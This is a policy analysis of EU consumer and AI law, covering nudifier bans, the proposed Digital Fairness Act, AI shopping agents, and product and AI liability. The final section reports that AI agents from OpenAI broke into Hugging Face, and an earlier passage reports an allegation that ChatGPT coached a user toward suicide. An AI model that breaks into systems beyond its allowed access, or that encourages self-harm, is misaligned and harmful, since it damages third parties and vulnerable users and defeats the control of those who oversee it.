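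The omnibus took a more direct approach to "nudifiers". Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, caused an outcry by making large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Parliament and the Council then added a ban to Article 5 on AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for the purpose and those whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Authorities do not have to prove significant harm in each case or show that anyone's decision was distorted. Lawmakers could agree on this because almost nobody defends nudifiers, whereas many people defend commercial persuasion.

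### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is a regulation that would cover unfair practices offline as well as online. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) considers the Act's name misleading for that reason. The Act would carry over the content of the 2005 directive and add a chapter of new digital rules. Breaking any of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice.

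Article 10 of the proposal would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces in nearly the same words as the DSA, but would apply to every trader. It comes with a blacklist of practices that are always illegal. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the full list has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, and the Commission could add further dark patterns without a new law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says the ten include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The second could settle the chatbot case, because an authority might no longer need to argue about undue influence if the app pleaded several times.

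The new test of vulnerability is harder to assess. It would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), is less satisfied, pointing out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. The gravity requirement might cover a divorce but not ordinary loneliness, although a company can exploit both.

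Article 17 covers addictive features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. For adults, companies would mostly have to provide a way to turn these features off.

The proposed rules on personalised prices are narrow. A trader could not use profiling to set a price in a way likely to cause harm if it knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. It would not have to collect extra data to find out, so the ban is less likely to apply to a company that avoids learning who is vulnerable. Traders could still charge other adults more if their data suggests they will pay. On personalised advertising, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that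 the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on ads that exploit vulnerabilities. The proposal would ban only ads that target minors or use sensitive data, such as health information.

Articles 26 and 27 concern AI agents that buy things for consumers. Dolejš explains that on first use the customer would have to choose one of three settings, which the customer could change at any time: approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (for example, those above a maximum price), or let the agent conclude contracts alone. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the impact assessment cites, calls this the most innovative part of the proposal. He says the duty to inform consumers is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents". The law firm Bristows warns that the definition could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A rule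 for the riskiest agents would then apply to quite harmless software.

Companies would also have to let customers reach a human. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that businesses could keep their chatbots but would have to give existing customers with unsolved problems another option.

The Commission expects the measures to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The estimate includes the value of lost time as well as money, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out. The savings also depend on companies obeying the rules.

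### The argument over the off switch

The sharpest criticism from those who want stronger rules concerns Article 17. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn addictive features off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people came to resent the law. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens, made the same comparison and called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

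Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that many adults want these features. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports her example of "streaks", which count how many days in a row someone has exercised or practised a language. But a language learner who likes streaks could turn them on, so the example doesn't justify having them on by default. The better argument for the Commission is that most people never change a default, so some would miss features they would have enjoyed if these were off at the start. But leaving them on would, for the same reason, keep most people exposed to the harmful ones. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% favoured an opt-in, but that figure covers only respondents who supported EU action on addictive design.

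BEUC has been more supportive. In March 2026 it co-signed a letter, *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act*, and just before publication it supported the proposal as a source of clear red lines. In a policy brief published in May, Albert, Sax and Helberger traced manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on holding people's attention. If they are right, companies will keep inventing tricks faster than the Commission can list them, and a general ban like Article 10 will matter more than the blacklist.

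### Overlap and cost

Other business groups share the Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) objection that the law overlaps with existing rules. In March 2026, DigitalEurope's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026) complained that extra layers of regulation contradicted the Commission's promise to simplify. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticised the added bureaucracy and asked for better enforcement of existing law. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) accepted that vulnerable consumers need special attention, but called for the right balance.

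The complaint about overlap has some merit, and EDRi's adviser partly shares it. She wants lawmakers to clarify how the ban on manipulative design relates to the DSA, since different authorities could enforce similar rules. The proposal avoids some duplication by exempting platforms from its advertising rules where the DSA already covers them.

Her answer to industry is more convincing on enforcement. She agrees that existing law often bans dark patterns, but says that making authorities prove unfairness case by case has not stopped these practices. A blacklist makes the existing prohibition easier to enforce. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, likewise see the proposal as an important update whose benefits depend on consistent enforcement.

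Small firms have a separate complaint: the rules would apply to businesses of every size, and authorities would consider size only when setting penalties. All businesses would have 12 months after the law enters into force to redesign their websites, which is short according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A small shop that never used dark patterns should have little to change, but it would still have to check, and unlike a large platform, it probably has no lawyer to do so.

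### Cavazzini and the committee

Cavazzini, who chairs IMCO, welcomed the plan for a Digital Fairness Act in November 2025, but no public reaction from her to the proposal itself has been found. Van Sparrentak's criticism is not evidence of Cavazzini's view. IMCO discussed the coming law on 9 November 2026, two days before the Commission published the proposal. Ströbele Romero reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, told the meeting that most people can be cheated online and "we are all at risk", and that the liberal Jeannette Baljeu made a similar point. Their remarks suggest support in the committee for a broader test of vulnerability than the Commission's.

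Two features of the proposal match what Cavazzini has asked for in general terms. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, one regulation would replace 27 national versions of the directive. A companion proposal would let the Commission itself investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These powers depend on the switch to a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on either proposal.

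## Compensation for damage caused by AI

A complaint under the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the money goes to public funds. To get compensation, an injured person has to rely on liability law, which sets out when one party must pay for harm to another. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to update these rules for AI. One became the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault. Cavazzini's committee voted to reject it in May 2025, and the Commission withdrew it that October.

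### What a victim has to prove

Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that she suffered damage, that the other side did something wrong, usually by being careless, and that this caused the damage. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a victim claiming under the Product Liability Directive has to show only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution generally still has to pay.

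An expert can take apart a phone charger that caught fire, but someone harmed by an AI system usually sees only its output. The company holds the test results and logs, and the same question may get a different answer the next day, so the victim may be unable even to reproduce the mistake. To prove fault, she would have to find out what the developer did and what a careful developer would have done. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission's 2022 argument that rules based on fault were "not suited to handling liability claims" of this kind.

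Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but defect and causation remain difficult to prove. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, because a system that errs once in ten thousand cases may be as safe as anyone can expect. Causation is especially hard to show when a person acted on the output. If a doctor follows a program's bad suggestion, for example, the software company can blame the doctor. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study from a non-profit that works on European law reform, points out that national law still governs many of these disputes.

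### How the Product Liability Directive works

The directive replaces one from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the company's servers. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

A genuine service is not a product, but with AI the two can be hard to tell apart. The European Law Institute suggests asking who mainly uses the software. It is a product if the customer uses it as a tool, but if the company uses it to deliver something else, the customer is buying a service. By this test, a companion chatbot is clearly a product. Even a company that sells a service might be liable as the manufacturer of defective software it built to provide that service. The Court of Justice has yet to settle either point.

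The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health | Anxiety or distress below that level |
| Damage to property | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work |
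| Financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as lost wages | Purely financial losses, such as money lost through flawed investment software |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The committees wanted to exclude data losses of up to €1,000, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products* reported, but the final text has no such threshold.

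Psychological harm may be the most important addition for chatbots. The European Law Institute expects cases like those in the United States to reach European courts. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a user for their platforms' design and for failing to warn of the risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. European claimants would have to show a recognised medical condition and prove that the software caused it, even though the person harmed may already have been unwell.

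A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, an unofficial record of the legislation, the factors courts must consider include how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects it. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update.

To get evidence, the victim must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose what it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume a defect if:

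- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If a case is so technically complex that the victim faces "excessive difficulties" even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

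The presumption about safety rules probably extends to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those postponed requirements apply, victims will have fewer breaches to cite.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Liability normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since developers often cannot predict how a system will behave.

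In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini (2025) objects that this defence brings fault back into a supposedly strict regime. Bertolini also notes that few people sued under the 1985 directive and even fewer won. The new rules on evidence address one likely reason for this, but victims still have to establish a defect.

### A wrong dose from a health app

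Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that calculates her insulin dose from photographs of her meals. Its maker launched it in 2027 in a country that has adopted the new rules. One evening the app counts a bowl of pasta twice and recommends double the dose she needs. She injects it, collapses, breaks her hip and misses two months of work.

She can sue the company that made the app without showing that it was careless. Her injury and lost wages both count as damage. Twice the correct dose after an ordinary photograph looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. If the dose had been only 15% too high, she would need the company's logs and test results to show that the app made such errors more often than users should have to accept.

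The company might reply that its terms told users to check every dose. But the directive's preamble now makes clear, as the Council wanted, that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. The company could also argue that she gave herself the injection. That defence is weak here because people use the app to decide how much to inject. A court could still reduce her compensation if the dose was so absurd that she should have noticed.

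A more difficult defence is that the app merely supplied information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. An app that calculates a dose for a particular patient is much more like a medical device than a newspaper. The claim would be less certain if a general chatbot had suggested the dose, because its maker would argue that the answer was only information and that nobody is entitled to expect medical accuracy from a general assistant.

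If she had spotted the mistake and paid a doctor €80 to work out the right dose, she could not recover the money under the directive, because it would be a purely financial loss.

### The votes and the wait for national laws

IMCO handled the Product Liability Directive jointly with the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). The rapporteurs were Vlad-Marius Botoș, a Romanian liberal, for IMCO and Pascal Arimont, a Belgian Christian Democrat, for JURI. Cavazzini chaired the ten-minute joint meeting of 9 October 2023. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Zápis ze schůze konané dne 9. října 2023* (2023), record that the committees approved the report by 33 votes to 2 and that she voted in favour. In March 2024, the full Parliament voted 543 to 6, with 58 abstentions, to approve the text agreed with the Council.

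Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three that had done so by about August 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. It lists twelve more with drafts, seven that had taken only initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) with no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more than three countries have probably done so by now. If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to use the older national rules.

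The laws will differ even after every country has acted. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. The same app maker could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

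The AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's fault-based law but made fault and causation easier to prove. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains the directive's two main tools. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claim was plausible, even before the victim had sued. Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's breach of duty caused the AI's output. To benefit from it, the victim would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage.

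The main beneficiaries would have been people with claims outside the Product Liability Directive. Suppose a life insurer uses a software company's pricing system that treats foreign-sounding names as a sign of higher risk, and a customer pays €400 a year too much as a result. The Product Liability Directive does not cover him because he has lost only money, and it gives him no claim against the insurer because the insurer only uses the system. The woman in the earlier example whose bank refused her a loan would have the same problem.

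He has rights under the EU's laws against ethnic discrimination. These already shift the burden of proof to the insurer once he presents facts that suggest discrimination, but he has no such facts because he sees only his own premium. The AI Liability Directive could have helped him get them. Because the AI Act lists life insurance pricing as high-risk, he could have asked a court for the insurer's records of the system. If the insurer had refused, the court would have presumed that the insurer had breached its duty.

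He could still have lost. His claim needed enough support to be plausible, and national law would have decided what compensation he could get. Judging by its preamble, the directive also would not have covered decisions in which the AI only advised a person. An insurer could have used this loophole by having an employee approve each premium. A Verfassungsblog post suggested that courts might have closed it with the reasoning of the *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated an automated score as a decision if it largely determined the outcome.

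Supporters of liability rules also found the proposal weak. In 2022 BEUC objected that consumers would still have to prove fault when an AI service harmed them. Bertolini concluded that the presumption gave claimants little help compared with what they first had to prove, and that courts would probably fall back on familiar national rules.

### How the proposal failed

JURI led Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive, with Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur. IMCO's role was to give an opinion, and its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, recommended rejecting the directive in January 2025. When IMCO debated the text on 28 January, the Social Democrats and the radical left supported it, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

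On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that the Commission left open the possibility of a different proposal. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble.

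IMCO kept working on its opinion. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was "not to bully companies" but to protect small businesses and people. On 7 April, civil society groups asked the Commission to start preparing new rules immediately. In their letter, CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they accepted that the proposal needed improvement and asked for liability without proof of fault. Two days later, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told JURI that the EU should first implement the AI Act in full.

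On 20 May 2025 IMCO adopted its opinion by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. In it, the committee called on JURI to propose rejecting the AI liability directive. The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October, before JURI had voted on it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that JURI decided on 3 December not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

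There is no known record of how Cavazzini voted in May 2025, or of any statement by her on the AI Liability Directive. The opinion shows what 32 members of her committee thought. Two of her fellow Greens, van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, criticised the withdrawal, and her general argument for one European rule instead of 27 would support a common liability law, but neither fact shows that she was among the 15.

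### Does existing law suffice?

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on IMCO, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary". She cited stakeholders who knew of no case that fell outside current law, and said product liability and national law gave consumers enough ways to sue. In its opinion, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios and had no market data. The committee feared predatory lawsuits and less innovation. CCIA also welcomed the withdrawal, according to Sifted.

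The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because people who cannot find out why an AI system harmed them seldom sue. The committee had a better reason to wait and see how the Product Liability Directive worked, since nobody had yet been able to use it in May 2025. But we will learn nothing by waiting about discrimination that causes only financial loss, because the directive's text plainly excludes it. Hahn has to rely on national law for such losses. National courts can often apply general rules to new kinds of harm, as Bertolini accepts, but this is less predictable and less efficient, so a man who has overpaid €400 is unlikely to sue.

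Voss argued that the withdrawal would hurt businesses too. He accused the Commission of "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", and said European start-ups would have to deal with 27 legal systems. Nannini makes a similar argument in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. The civil society letter added that liability rules impose no duties before a product goes on sale and apply only if it does harm. That somewhat understates the burden, since companies would have to insure themselves against claims.

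The AI Liability Directive would probably have done less for businesses than Voss suggested. It harmonised only rules of evidence, so companies would still have needed advice on each country's liability law. Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that Virkkunen made a related objection, telling JURI that countries implement directives differently and that she preferred regulations. This is a good reason to propose a regulation, which Parliament had requested in 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. That resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Bertolini also favours strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. If the law also covered financial loss, the man with the overpriced insurance would then know whom to sue and would not have to prove fault.

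### The renewed debate of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of Parliament argued that this and similar incidents exposed gaps in the law. The Product Liability Directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. It also covers only products placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude a system that is still being tested. The AI Liability Directive would have covered damage to companies, but only by helping them prove fault.

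In the full Parliament on 22 October 2026, van Sparrentak called for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, who had been IMCO's rapporteur on the omnibus, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply does not answer the point made by Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, that the AI Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims.

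Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments had been very reluctant. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Síkela said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. A new proposal would need the agreement of the same governments. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have made one.
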